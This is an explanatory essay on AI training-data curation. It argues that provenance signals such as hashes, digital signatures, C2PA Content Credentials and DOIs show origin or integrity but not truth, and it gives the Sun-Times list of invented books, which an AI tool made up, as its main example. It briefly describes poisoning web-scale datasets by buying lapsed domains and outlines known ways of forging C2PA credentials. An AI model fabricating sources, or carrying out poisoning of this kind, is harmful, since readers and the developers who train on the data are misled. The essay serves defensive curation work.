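# Provenance and Veracity as Separate Problems in Curating AI Training Data

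## Two questions about a document: its origin and its truth

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on trillions of words. Choosing that text is called data curation, and it involves separate judgments about provenance and veracity. Provenance is the recorded history of a document: who made it, when, and who later changed it or passed it on. Veracity is whether the document's claims are true. Provenance doesn't establish veracity, since a document with a complete and accurate history can be full of false claims, and a true document may have no recorded history. Origin is often easier to check than truth, so curators are tempted to use it as a substitute.

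In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer carried a special section, "Heat Index: Your Guide to the Best of Summer", with a list of recommended books. More than half did not exist (Fortune, 2025). The writer, Marco Buscaglia, had used AI for research and not double-checked its output.

The list's origin is well established. The Sun-Times really did distribute it, and NPR's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* traced it further back. The list had no byline and was part of a package that the paper had licensed from King Features, a unit of Hearst Newspapers, and Buscaglia had generated some of it with AI. A reader holding the newspaper could see only that the Sun-Times had distributed it. Most of the list was false, and a cryptographic signature from the newspaper would have been valid even though the invented novels didn't exist.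 Buscaglia told NPR that the people at the Sun-Times "trust that the content they purchase is accurate", which meant they relied on the list's source instead of checking its contents.

### The basic terms

A document's provenance is its history, which can support a judgment that the document is authentic, meaning that it is what it purports to be and comes from the source it names. The reading list was authentic as a page of the Sun-Times. *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Murray and Sternfeld, 2026) is a report from a Library of Congress-led group for libraries, archives and museums. Murray and Sternfeld point out that trust in a source's authenticity does not extend to the veracity of its content, which they leave to researchers and subject experts to judge. In slides for a webinar two months later, they wrote that authenticity "does NOT mean that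 the content is factually correct".

Integrity, the property of being unaltered since some earlier moment, is narrower than authenticity. The *Glossary* (2025) of the InterPARES 2 Project, an international research project on preserving digital records, treats integrity as one of two components of authenticity. The other is identity, the characteristics that distinguish a document from every other. If someone forges a letter on Monday, a copy that matches it bit for bit on Friday has integrity but not authenticity. An authenticity signal is a technical mark, such as a hash, a digital signature, a Content Credential or a DOI, that supports a statement about origin, identity or integrity.

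Source reliability is how often a source's claims of a given kind are true. The kind of claim matters because a newspaper can be dependable on election results but careless about a summer supplement it licenses from another company. Because reliability is a rate over many claims, it gives only the probability that the next claim is true, which is why intelligence analysts grade a source and its information on separate scales.

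Veracity is a property of claims, so calling a whole document true or false is shorthand. The Sun-Times list, for example, mixed real books with invented ones. Most sentences in a novel make no factual claim, and a correct statement about who is mayor can become false after the next election. Reported speech is trickier, because an article can accurately report which novels the Sun-Times recommended and still lead a careless reader or a model to believe that all of them exist.

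Quality is the loosest of these words. People who build training corpora usually use it to mean that a text is worth training on because it is fluent, properly formatted and informative, with little spam or repetition. A text can meet these criteria without being true. A tidy list of invented novels with plausible plot summaries would probably meet most of them.

### Four combinations of origin and truth

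Because origin and truth can vary independently, there are four cases to keep in mind.

| Case | Example | Origin | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic and true | Greg Egan's 2018 proof about permutations | Egan put it out under a known name | Mathematicians checked the proof and it holds |
| Authentic and false | A birth certificate with the wrong date | The registry really issued it | The birth took place on another day |
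| Unknown or forged origin, but true | A proof on the message board 4chan, 2011 | Nobody knows who wrote it | The proof holds |
| Forged and false | The Donation of Constantine | A forger produced it long after Constantine's death | The emperor never made the gift |

Both proofs concern a puzzle from fans of an anime series, who wanted to know how many episodes they would have to watch to see a season in every possible order. An anonymous poster on 4chan proved a lower bound, which for a 14-episode season is 93,884,313,611 episodes, and asked readers to look for loopholes. According to Quanta Magazine (2018), apparently only one professional mathematician noticed the proof at the time, and did not check it carefully. Seven years later Egan, a science fiction novelist, proved an upper bound, and the renewed interest brought the old post to light. *A lower bound on the length of the shortest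 superpattern* (Anonymous 4chan Poster, Houston and colleagues, 2018), the formal write-up, credits the unknown author first and traces the argument from an archived 4chan thread to a fan wiki to the paper. The proof's provenance is therefore partly documented, but the person who wrote it remains unidentified.

That person's identity turned out not to matter, because anyone with the training can check a proof just by reading it. Most documents can't be checked this way. Reading a birth certificate, for example, isn't enough to confirm the date of birth on it.

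The certificate is an example from Duranti (1989), in *Diplomatics*. Luciana Duranti is an archival scholar at the University of British Columbia, and diplomatics is the discipline that studies how documents come into being, what forms they take and how people pass them on. It grew out of disputes over forgeries. Among the humanists who prepared the ground was Lorenzo Valla, who showed in the fifteenth century that the deed recording Constantine's donation to Pope Silvester was a fake. Duranti also describes a kind of medieval forgery that belongs in the third row of the table. Fires and wars destroyed title deeds, and without a deed the right counted as non-existent. Owners therefore wrote new deeds with the same content and counterfeited the signatures and seals. The replacements were forgeries, and what was in them was true. (An owner rewriting a lost deed could presumably also add a field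 or two, and nothing in the forged seal would help a later reader to tell.)

### Duranti's distinction: authentic records and reliable ones

The 1989 article uses "authentic" in three senses: legal, diplomatic and historical. Confusingly, it counts a document as historically authentic when its information is true. Duranti's *Reliability and Authenticity* (1995) makes a more useful distinction. A record is authentic when it is the document it claims to be, and reliable when a user can treat it as the fact it is evidence of. For example, an official who holds a reliable certificate of citizenship can assume that the person is a citizen.

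In Duranti's account, only two things make a record reliable. One is completeness of form, above all a date and a signature, which tie the statement to a moment and to a person responsible for it. The other is control over how the record is created: who has the authority to sign it, whether different people must record the same fact, and where the record goes next. Duranti would act on a memo that a manager signed and routed through the records office, but would verify the same memo if it were sent straight to an employee's email, even though both are originals. A copy can even be more reliable than its original, as when Roman municipal officials followed a public procedure to transcribe private agreements into public registers.

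Authenticating a record after it is made does not make it more reliable. Authentication guarantees only that nobody has manipulated, substituted or falsified the record since its completion. If someone hastily writes an electronic message with no set form and no supervision, then seals or time-stamps it, the record is authentic but no better as evidence than it was before. In 1995, Duranti complained that the makers of electronic records were putting their effort into such seals while becoming less careful about how they made the records. These priorities were wrong, since authentic but unreliable records are of no use to anyone who wants to know what happened.

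Reliability in Duranti's sense is a reason to presume that a record is true. It differs from veracity because the presumption can be wrong. For example, a registry can follow its rules and still record the wrong date of birth. It also differs from source reliability, which is a source's track record. The InterPARES 2 Project glossary defines reliability as a record's trustworthiness "as a statement of fact" and has a separate entry for accuracy, the degree to which information is correct and truthful.

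### What carried over to machine-learning data

Pejathaya (2026), in *New Open-Access Article*, summarises work by Frances Corry, who traces how frameworks from archival theory shaped the way AI researchers document their data. One example is "Datasheets for Datasets", which proposes that every dataset come with a written account of how and why its makers assembled it. Corry then asks whether archives could adopt some of these practices in turn.

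In *Tracing the Data Trail*, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) survey 95 publications on where language models' data comes from. They adopt a definition of data provenance as a record of the origins and processing of data. They leave out data quality because they think it deserves its own survey, but they do expect provenance to help against misinformation, since investigators can trace a bad output back to its flawed source. That seems right, but someone must first establish that the output is false.

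Of the two concepts in Duranti's 1995 article, reliability is harder to apply to training data. In the keynote *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives*, Duranti (2025) said that archivists define data as the smallest meaningful units of information in a record, while AI specialists use the word for organised information of any size or form, "be it facts or not". A record is reliable because the activity that produced it was regulated. A scraped web page typically comes with an address and a date, but no information about how its author came to know what is on it. A curator can often establish that the page is authentic, but there may be no procedure behind it to assess for reliability.

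Duranti's 1989 article also notes that ancient law treated documents as authentic if they were kept in a designated temple, treasury or archive. People responded by presenting forgeries to the records offices. A curator who admits every page from an approved list of websites gives forgers much the same opportunity.

### From web page to answer

A web page goes through several stages before it affects a chatbot's answers. The first is crawling, in which a program called a crawler follows links from page to page and saves what it finds, normally with the web address and the time of the visit.

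Developers then remove duplicates, spam and unwanted languages, and apply quality filters, which are rules or classifiers that score documents to determine which enter the training corpus. Sometimes one score combines signs of origin with signs of quality. For instance, a classifier that gives higher scores to pages resembling those of a respected reference site rewards style and source together. This mixed filtering makes it hard to work out afterwards why a given page was included. The filtered corpus can still be vast. Hohensinner and colleagues give the size of FineWeb, a corpus of refined web text, as up to 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 44 terabytes.

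Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it gets better at predicting each next token in this text. The weights do not link back to the documents by default. Unless developers add a record of origin, the model can rely only on source cues, meaning anything in or beside a text that indicates where it came from, such as a web address, a named institution or a professional style.

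Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material, such as example answers or people's judgments about which of two responses is better. It mostly shapes how a model responds, though it can also teach or suppress particular claims.

In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a collection of documents when a user asks a question and gives the model the passages it finds. The model answers from those passages, and its weights don't change. Finn and Khosrowi discuss such assistants for historical collections in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of instant history*. A user can ask one to summarise what happened on 1 January 1944 and get a short text with references to archival sources. Those references are a form of attribution, which links a model's statement to a document that supports it, whether or not the document is right. For example,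 a system that recommends one of Buscaglia's invented novels and cites the Sun-Times has attributed its claim correctly.

### What "model belief" means

A model belief is a claim that a model, after training, consistently treats as true in its answers to varied questions. The term implies nothing about inner experience.

A single answer is poor evidence that a model believes a claim. The model may be completing a memorised sentence, repeating an assumption in the user's question, or copying from a passage supplied by a retrieval system. A better test is to ask about the claim in many different ways, without the source document in the model's context. For one of the invented novels, a researcher might ask who wrote it, ask which of four titles is made up, request a reading plan that would naturally include the book, and then insist that no such book exists to see whether the model agrees.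 The score is the share of answers that treat the book as real.

That score needs a baseline, because a model may answer yes to any plausible title. Suppose a model treats the novel as real in 17 of 20 questions (85%), and an otherwise identical model trained without the reading list does so in 6 of 20 (30%). The list then accounts for roughly 55 percentage points, though a test this small is noisy.

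Asking a model varied questions is a good way to expose a shaky belief, because the answers start to contradict one another. It works much less well for a coherent error, which is a set of false statements that agree with one another or follow one rule. If a hundred websites each garble a real title differently, the correct version probably remains the most common. If they all describe the same nonexistent novel, with the same author and plot, a model trained on them can answer every question consistently and be wrong each time. Somebody has to look the book up in a library catalogue to discover the error.

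## What hashes, signatures, Content Credentials and DOIs prove

Hashes, signatures, Content Credentials and DOIs each support only a narrow statement about a document's bytes, signer, recorded history or registration. They can't reveal that a novel doesn't exist, as a library catalogue can. They still help curators catch tampering, and a confirmed origin can count as evidence about a document's accuracy when the source has a known track record. People make mistakes when they assume a successful check covers more than the software examined.

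### Hashes

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, pads the file, cuts it into 512-bit blocks and mixes the blocks one after another into a running 256-bit value. The final value is the digest, which people usually write as 64 hexadecimal digits.

The same file always gives the same digest, but even the smallest edit changes the whole digest. The two sentences below differ only in the full stop.

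| Text | First 16 digits of the SHA-256 digest |
|---|---|
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | d7a8fbb307d78094 |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog. | ef537f25c895bfa7 |

There are 2^256 (roughly 10^77) possible digests, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files share one. If a curator records a page's digest today and gets the same digest from a copy next year, the two are identical for all practical purposes. The match establishes integrity, but the digest contains no information about who wrote the page. The curator also has to keep the recorded digest safe, since an attacker who can replace both the page and the digest can make them match.

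Hashes matter for training data because the makers of some large datasets, especially of images, distribute only a list of web addresses, from which each user downloads the content. That content can change between the day the makers index it and the day someone downloads it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed that an attacker can change it deliberately, for example by buying a domain name that its owner has let lapse. If the list also stores a hash of each item as the makers saw it, the downloader can discard anything that no longer matches.

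This defence also discards content that has changed harmlessly, such as a resized image, and it protects false content as well as true. Suppose a health site gives the wrong dose for a medicine on the day of indexing and corrects the page a week later. The corrected page fails the check, while an archived copy with the wrong dose passes.

### Digital signatures

A digital signature connects a digest to a signer. The signer generates two matching keys, a private key to keep secret and a public key to share. To sign a document, the signer's software computes the document's digest and uses the private key to calculate a signature from it. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature against the document. The check succeeds only if the signature was made from that exact digest with the matching private key, so changing even a comma in the document makes it fail.

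The signature links the document only to a key, which is a large number, so a certificate is used to link the key to a name. An organisation called a certificate authority checks who holds the key, then issues a certificate with the holder's name, the public key and an expiry date, and signs it with its own key. Web browsers use this kind of certificate, known as X.509, to check websites. The verifying software keeps a list of trusted authorities and follows the chain of signatures from the document's certificate back to one of them.

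A successful signature check establishes that someone with access to the private key signed these exact bytes, and that a trusted authority had associated the key with a particular name. Readers usually infer that the named person or organisation signed the document, which is normally right but depends on the authority having done its checks and the owner having kept the key secret.

A signature check can succeed on a false document even if no one has misbehaved. If a registry mistakenly signs a birth certificate that gives the wrong date, for example, the signature is still valid.

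Someone who steals a signing key can produce signatures indistinguishable from the owner's. The owner can ask the authority that issued the certificate to revoke it, which tells others to stop relying on it, but this works only if verifying software checks for revocations. Revocation also casts doubt on everything the owner signed before the theft.

If a signing key is stolen, trusted time-stamps help separate the owner's signatures from the thief's. The signer sends a digest of the signature to an independent time-stamp authority, which adds the current time and signs the result to show that the signature existed by then. A verifier can keep accepting signatures time-stamped before the theft and reject the rest.

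### Content Credentials

Content Credentials combine hashes, signatures and certificates with a structured history of a file. They come from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. By February 2026, C2PA (2026) counted more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications.

The technical name for a credential is a manifest, and C2PA (2025) divides it into three components:

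- Assertions are statements about the file, such as what device made it and what somebody did to it.
- The claim lists the assertions and connects them to the signer.
- The claim signature is a digital signature that makes later tampering with the manifest detectable.

Every manifest must contain an assertion about actions, such as "created" or "edited", and another with a hash that binds the manifest to the file.

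C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the technical specification, uses a photograph as an example. A compatible camera creates assertions containing details of the camera, a thumbnail and hashes of the photograph. It lists these in a claim, signs the claim and embeds all of this in the JPEG file as a manifest. If someone later crops the picture in compatible software, the software adds a new manifest to the picture's history and lists the original photograph as an "ingredient".

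Software called a validator then verifies the signature, checks the signer's certificate against a list of trusted authorities, examines the assertions and recomputes the hash of the file. If every check passes, the holder of a trusted certificate signed these assertions about this file, and the protected parts have not changed since.

The assertions in a credential may be wrong. In the 2025 paper, C2PA states that credentials show only whether provenance data is well formed, untampered with and from a trusted signer, not "whether a given set of provenance data is 'true'". The specification has a similar disclaimer, with "good" or "bad" in place of "true". Both disclaimers concern the file's history, and even if that history is accurate, the picture can still be misleading.

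The word "authenticity" in the coalition's name adds to the confusion. The specification's glossary defines it as a set of facts that software can verify as free from tampering, which is close to integrity. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), a critical security study of C2PA, uses the same word for whether content truthfully represents real events, which is veracity. It also criticizes promotional material for sometimes overstating what the technology can do.

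#### A staged scene and a photograph of a screen

A photographer could hire actors to play wounded civilians, take their picture with a C2PA camera, and caption it as the aftermath of an air strike. The manifest would correctly give the camera, time and place, and show that nobody had edited the image, but the caption would be false. Better cryptography would not help, because the scene was staged before the picture was taken.

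Someone could also generate a picture of a burning street with AI, display it on a good monitor and photograph the monitor. The manifest would again be accurate, because a camera did capture that light at that time. But a viewer who sees that a camera took the picture will probably conclude that the street burned.

The C2PA specification calls this trick a "picture-of-picture attack". One possible defence is a depth map, an assertion that records how far each part of the scene was from the camera. A monitor is flat, so its depth map would not fit a picture of a long street, and the specification includes a code for flagging such a mismatch. But depth maps are optional, and they would not expose the scene staged with hired actors, because its depth map would match the picture.

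#### A false history with a valid signature

A camera can also sign an image of a scene it never captured. Golaszewski and colleagues describe how Adam Horshack used a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. When Golaszewski and colleagues later checked the image, Adobe's validator reported the signature as valid and another, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither reported the revocation.

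The specification makes revocation checks optional, out of concern for privacy. Validators that do check may only ask the authority about one certificate at a time, which can reveal something about what a user is inspecting. Golaszewski and colleagues would prefer to let validators download a complete list of revoked certificates, which they consider more private, but the specification forbids this. It does recommend that signers put the certificate's status in the manifest. This helps show that the certificate was good at the time of signing, but not whether it was revoked later.

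Leaving something out of the manifest can be easier still. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, generated 500 images with the AI model Stable Diffusion XL and embedded an invisible watermark in each to mark it as synthetic. They then made two kinds of manifest, both of which passed the cryptographic checks. One recorded that an AI model had created the image. The other misleadingly recorded only an edit in "PhotoEditor/2.0" and omitted the field for the type of source.

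In its implementation guidance, C2PA tells toolmakers to fill in the source type when a tool creates content. The misleading manifest recorded an edit instead of a creation, so this instruction didn't apply. A validator that checks only the manifest can't detect that the original content was synthetic.

The images still carried their watermarks, so Nemecek and colleagues built a check that compares the watermark with the manifest. It classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 1,500 that they had compressed, cropped or degraded to imitate a screenshot. But the check works only if the AI system added a watermark and the verifier has a detector for it. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking.

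Another limit of the experiment is that Nemecek and colleagues signed the manifests with certificates they had made themselves. A validator that checks C2PA's trust list should therefore accept the signature as intact but not recognise the signer. A real attacker would want a tool or device with a trusted certificate, and Horshack's Nikon suggests this is feasible.

#### Dates, places and expiry

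Golaszewski and colleagues also changed the GPS coordinates in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone. A validator called Proofmode Verify displayed the false location and did not detect the change, although location is among the details that a journalist or historian would care about most. A manifest can exclude parts of a file from its hash, for example so that a photographer can remove a location later, and the phone puts the coordinates in an excluded part.

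They also replaced time-stamps. The time-stamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the time-stamp, so an attacker can remove it and attach another. An honest time-stamp authority stamps only the current time, so this trick works best for passing off an old picture as a recent one.

C2PA's implementation guidance describes a hypothetical attacker, Mallory, who takes a video of civil unrest that is several years old, strips out its manifest and signs a new one to support a story about recent unrest. The new signature is valid. A news producer who doubts the video can expose the fraud by using a fingerprint of it to search a repository for the original manifest, then comparing the dates. This works only if the original creator stored a manifest there.

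Checks can also fail on unaltered files. One image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, even though the specification is meant to let manifests with trusted time-stamps remain valid indefinitely. A curator who rejected every file with a failed credential would discard true documents along with forged ones.

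C2PA says its conformance programme guards against bad implementations. Toolmakers sign a legal agreement and provide evidence that their products meet the specification. Golaszewski and colleagues respond that certification relies largely on the makers' own reports, that nobody examines the source code, and that even a fully compliant product has the specification's flaws. They say that version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of their suggestions but that version 2.4, from April 2026, addresses none of their remaining concerns.

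Most of these problems have engineering solutions. C2PA could require revocation checks, bind time-stamps to the signed data and protect the whole file. These changes would make a manifest better evidence of who signed what and when, but they would not make an honest signer's mistakes less likely.

### Credentials in plain text, and what happens when crawlers collect it

Language models learn mostly from text, but C2PA did not support plain text documents until version 2.3, in January 2026. Unlike a JPEG, a plain text file has no separate place for metadata, so C2PA's *Content Credentials* describes in an appendix how to hide the manifest in the text itself.

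The scheme hides the manifest in invisible Unicode characters called variation selectors, which normally determine which version of the preceding character software displays. There are 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so the scheme writes the manifest as a string of these characters at the end of the visible text. A validator finds the invisible characters, sets them aside, converts the remaining text to a standard encoding and compares its hash with the one in the manifest. Anyone who copies and pastes the whole text also copies the manifest without seeing it.

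Each of these characters takes three or four bytes in the usual encoding, so a 5,000-byte manifest could add almost 20,000 bytes to a text, many times the length of a short news item.

Constable and Hadley (2026) raise a different objection in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a background paper for the committee that maintains Unicode, arguing that the scheme uses valid characters in a way that violates the standard's rules for variation selectors. The committee had already considered a proposal to mark AI text with invisible control characters, and generally agreed with its reviewers that such information belongs in higher-level markup. Constable and Hadley concede that C2PA's design is unlikely to disrupt text search or display. They suspect that one reason for the hurry is the European Union's AI Act, which requires machine-readable labels on AI-generated content.

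Version 2.4 expands the options for embedding a manifest to three, according to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* by Encypher, a company that sells related services. Plain text can still use the invisible characters. Source code and similar formats can carry a visible block inside a comment. A web page's head, the part of the HTML code that browsers read but don't display, can hold either the manifest in a script element or a link to it. The web page method matters most for training data because crawlers mainly collect web pages.

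Nobody seems to have published a test of whether these credentials survive crawling and cleaning, though few probably would. A crawler that saves the complete HTML keeps a manifest in the page's head. But the next step in preparing a corpus is usually to extract the readable text, which discards the head and any scripts, along with the manifest.

Invisible characters at the end of an article have a better chance of surviving text extraction, unless a cleaning program removes them. Even if they survive, the hash probably won't match, because it covers the text exactly as the publisher signed it. Removing a repeated paragraph or a photo caption, or splitting a long article into passages for a retrieval system, changes the hash. The validator would then report a mismatch even though every remaining sentence was the publisher's own.

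Images have the same problem. Nemecek and colleagues point out that saving a picture in another format or recompressing it invalidates the hash, even if the picture looks unchanged. C2PA acknowledges in its guidance that platforms may routinely remove or corrupt metadata. Its remedy is to look up the lost manifest in a repository, using either a watermark in the picture or a fingerprint calculated from it. Fingerprint matches are approximate, so C2PA recommends that a person review them, which is hardly possible for a web-scale dataset.

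A curator who wants to use credentials should probably validate each page's credentials during the crawl, before any cleaning, and store the signer's name, the date and the result with the extracted text. The credentials then don't have to survive cleaning, but later users have to trust the curator's record of them. Most existing text has no credentials to validate because people published it before these methods existed.

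### DOIs

A digital object identifier, or DOI, is a string such as 10.1000/182 that identifies an object, often a journal article. The part before the slash belongs to an organisation, such as a publisher, which chooses the rest. The organisation registers each DOI through a registration agency, along with a web address and a description of the object. When a reader follows the DOI, a central service sends them to the registered address. If the publisher moves its website, it updates that address so that old citations keep working.

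A working DOI shows that someone with access to a registered prefix created it and supplied an address that leads somewhere. It is a weaker guarantee of integrity than a hash because it contains no digest of the file, so the website's owner can replace the file without changing the DOI.

Researchers have come to associate DOIs with serious scholarship. Crossref, the registration agency that did most to popularise them, tried to correct this impression in a 2013 blog post. It wrote that "DOIs are just identifiers" and could equally well serve as serial numbers for car parts. It also criticised the "cargo-cult practice" of treating the presence of a DOI as a sign of authority.

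Different DOI agencies serve different customers. Crossref works mainly for publishers, broadly defined to include some repositories of working papers. DataCite works for data repositories, archives and national libraries. Another registry gives DOIs to films and television programmes, including pornographic films, as Crossref noted, so that companies can track them. An ordinary reader can't tell from a DOI which kind of agency issued it.

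A working DOI can lead to false content. For example, a retracted paper's DOI normally continues to work. Authors can also get a DOI without a journal's involvement by uploading their own manuscripts to a service such as FigShare. The DOI system has no test that would exclude a paper about an invented disease such as bixonimania.

A curator who counts each DOI as a separate publication can also overestimate how many sources support a claim, because one article can have more than one DOI. Crossref gave examples of an author's version and a publisher's version of the same article with separate DOIs, and of apparently identical articles with DOIs from two agencies. Crossref could check for duplicates among its own registrations but not across agencies.

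Readers also can't infer much about a document from a DOI that fails to resolve. Crossref describes one DOI that appeared in print long before anyone registered it. Readers tried to follow it 254 times in September 2012, without success. Across all DOIs with the same organisation's prefix, 377,001 of 378,790 attempts (99.5%) failed that month. By November the organisation had registered only 349 DOIs. The documents themselves may have been sound, since the links failed because the DOIs weren't registered.

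The records that publishers attach to a DOI can be more informative than the DOI itself. Crossref's Crossmark service helps readers check whether they have the latest version of a document, if its publisher takes part. A curator who looks up that record may learn about a correction that they would miss by checking only that a DOI is present.

### The four signals compared

The table assumes that the checking software works properly and that the signer's certificate comes from a trusted authority.

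| Signal | What a successful check proves | What it leaves open | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one from which someone computed the stored digest | Who made the file, and whether its claims were true at the time | An attacker replaces the digest along with the file; harmless edits and corrections cause a mismatch |
| Digital signature | The holder of a certified private key signed these exact bytes | Whether the rightful owner used the key, and whether the signer was right | A thief uses the key; verifying software ignores a revocation |
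| Content Credential | A certified signer attached these assertions to this file, and the protected parts are unchanged | Whether the assertions are accurate or complete, and whether the scene was what it seemed | The signer omits the use of AI; someone photographs a screen; cleaning removes the manifest or breaks the hash |
| DOI | An organisation registered this identifier and gave an address for it | Whether anyone reviewed the work, whether the file has changed, and whether its claims are true | Nobody registers the DOI or updates its address; one article has several DOIs |

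## When a document's origin is evidence that it is true

A confirmed origin can be strong evidence for a document's claims. When a central bank announces its interest rate, a reader who has verified that the bank issued the announcement has almost nothing left to check, because the bank sets the rate. But most authors report things they don't control, such as whether a drug works or when a ship sailed. The value of those reports depends on how often the author gets such things right.

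Origin may also be the only evidence available when a decision has to be made. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of the social network X, labels posts by the credibility of the websites they link to, because nobody has checked a post's claims when the platform first recommends it. A curator with billions of unchecked pages has much the same problem.

### Bayes' rule for a source's claim

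Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. If a source asserts a claim c, then:

odds of c afterwards = odds of c beforehand × P(asserts c | c true) / P(asserts c | c false)

The vertical bar means "given that", and the fraction is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 makes the claim more probable, a ratio below 1 makes it less probable, and a ratio of 1 leaves its probability unchanged.

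Suppose a historian finds a letter, apparently from a harbour master, saying that a certain ship left port on 3 May. Before reading it, the historian thought there was a 50% chance that the ship left that day (odds of 1). The real harbour master would write such a letter with probability 0.9 if the ship left that day and 0.1 if it didn't. A forger who knows nothing about the ship would write it with probability 0.5 either way.

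If the historian thinks the letter is 60% likely to be genuine, both possibilities count:

- P(asserts c | c true) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74
- P(asserts c | c false) = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26

The likelihood ratio is 0.74/0.26, or about 2.85, so the probability that the ship left on 3 May rises from 0.50 to 0.74. If an expert then authenticates the letter, the ratio becomes 0.9/0.1 = 9 and the probability rises to 0.90. But if the harbour master guessed departure dates, and was no more likely to write 3 May when it was the right date than when it was not, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.50 even if the expert authenticates the letter.

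| What the historian knows | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the ship left on 3 May |
|---|---|---|
| The harbour master is reliable, and the letter is 60% likely to be genuine | 2.85 | 0.74 |
| The harbour master is reliable, and the letter is genuine | 9 | 0.90 |
| The letter is a forgery | 1 | 0.50 |
| The letter is genuine, but the harbour master guessed | 1 | 0.50 |

Authentication lets the historian apply the harbour master's track record to this letter. It doesn't supply the track record, which has to come from somewhere else, such as a comparison of other letters with the ships' logs. (*Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) describes language models trained on a similar rule, in which a source with a stated reliability of 0.5 should never change the model's answer.)

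The starting probability matters too. If the letter reported a claim the historian thought only 1% likely, authenticating the letter would raise that probability to only 8%. Such a claim would also lower the probability that the unauthenticated letter is genuine, from 0.6 to about 0.24, because a reliable harbour master would rarely write something so improbable, while the forger would still do so half the time. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) study this two-way influence in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*.

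### The charge of genetic fallacy

Logic textbooks warn against the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from. *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), on the Blog of the APA, gives the example of smoking bans. Nazi Germany passed the first public smoking ban, and the tobacco industry later used this history to argue against bans in other countries. The argument was bad because the evidence that smoke harms bystanders doesn't depend on which government acted on it first.

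Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, replies that some inferences from origin are sound. If a belief comes from a process that produces true beliefs much more often than false ones, it is probably true. For example, someone with good eyesight who looks at a mat from a few feet away in daylight is nearly always right about whether a cat is on it. This is the same reasoning as in the authenticated letter example.

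It's much harder to argue from a bad origin to a false claim. As Klement points out, even a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right half the time. Learning that a belief came from one removes a reason to accept it but gives no reason to think it false. The forged letter likewise leaves the probability at 0.50, where it was before the historian read it. A source counts against a claim only if it is wrong more often than chance, which Klement thinks is rare. The medieval owners who forged replacements for their lost title deeds show why a curator shouldn't treat "forged" or "unknown" as another word for "false".

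Philosophers who study testimony disagree about how much a hearer needs to know about a speaker. According to *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main dispute is whether testimony is an independent source of authority. Reductionists say it isn't, and that trust in testimony must rest on other sources of knowledge such as perception, memory and inference. Anti-reductionists say it is, and one of them, Tyler Burge, holds that people may accept what others tell them unless they have stronger reasons not to.

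Goldman (2001) argues in *Experts* that evidence about the speaker matters on either view. Someone sitting in a parked car with their eyes closed hears a voice describing the passing traffic, and reasonably believes it. When they open their eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded, they lose whatever entitled them to believe the descriptions.

Goldman also points out that trusting speakers by default doesn't help when two of them contradict each other, because the hearer can't accept both claims. Documents on the web often contradict one another, so a curator who accepted Burge's principle would still need to know which sources have been right before.

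### Finding out a source's track record

Goldman suggests that an expert's track record may be the best evidence a layperson can have about that expert. But a layperson apparently can't tell whether the expert's past answers were right, or they wouldn't need the expert. Goldman answers that some claims become easy to check later. In 2000, few people could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. An astronomer who gets many such predictions right has earned trust on the ones nobody can check yet.

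Judging a source by its track record works well for weather forecasts and election predictions, but badly for claims that never become easy to check, such as what a medieval king intended. Sources that mostly make such claims may have a reputation without a record of checked claims to support it.

A track record also applies only to claims like the ones somebody checked. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Suppose that half of new drugs deserve an unfavourable report. For 95% of their reports to be favourable, the companies' researchers would have to praise 90% of the bad drugs even if they praised every good one. The likelihood ratio of their praise would be at most 1/0.9, or 1.11, so it would be almost no evidence that a drug was good.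 (The companies may have sponsored research on better drugs, in which case the ratio would be higher.) The same researchers might still be entirely dependable about the dose each patient received.

### When a site's average is applied to one page

Websites are the usual unit for scoring sources, because rating organisations such as Media Bias/Fact Check and NewsGuard publish scores for whole sites. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.81 between the two organisations' ratings, so they largely agree about which sites are good. That agreement doesn't show that either organisation can tell which article on a good site is wrong.

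Suppose a newspaper's site has 95 articles by its own staff, of which 98% are accurate, and 5 licensed from another company, of which 40% are accurate. Across the whole site, about 95% of articles are accurate. A curator who applies that average to a licensed article like the Sun-Times reading list will be far too confident in it.

*SoK* (2023), a review of machine learning for detecting misinformation, reports that labels for whole sources were inadequate proxies for the truth of single articles and hid differences between topics. It also describes a model trained only on political news sites, using credibility labels that correlated strongly with political bias. There is little reason to expect such a model to judge medical pages well.

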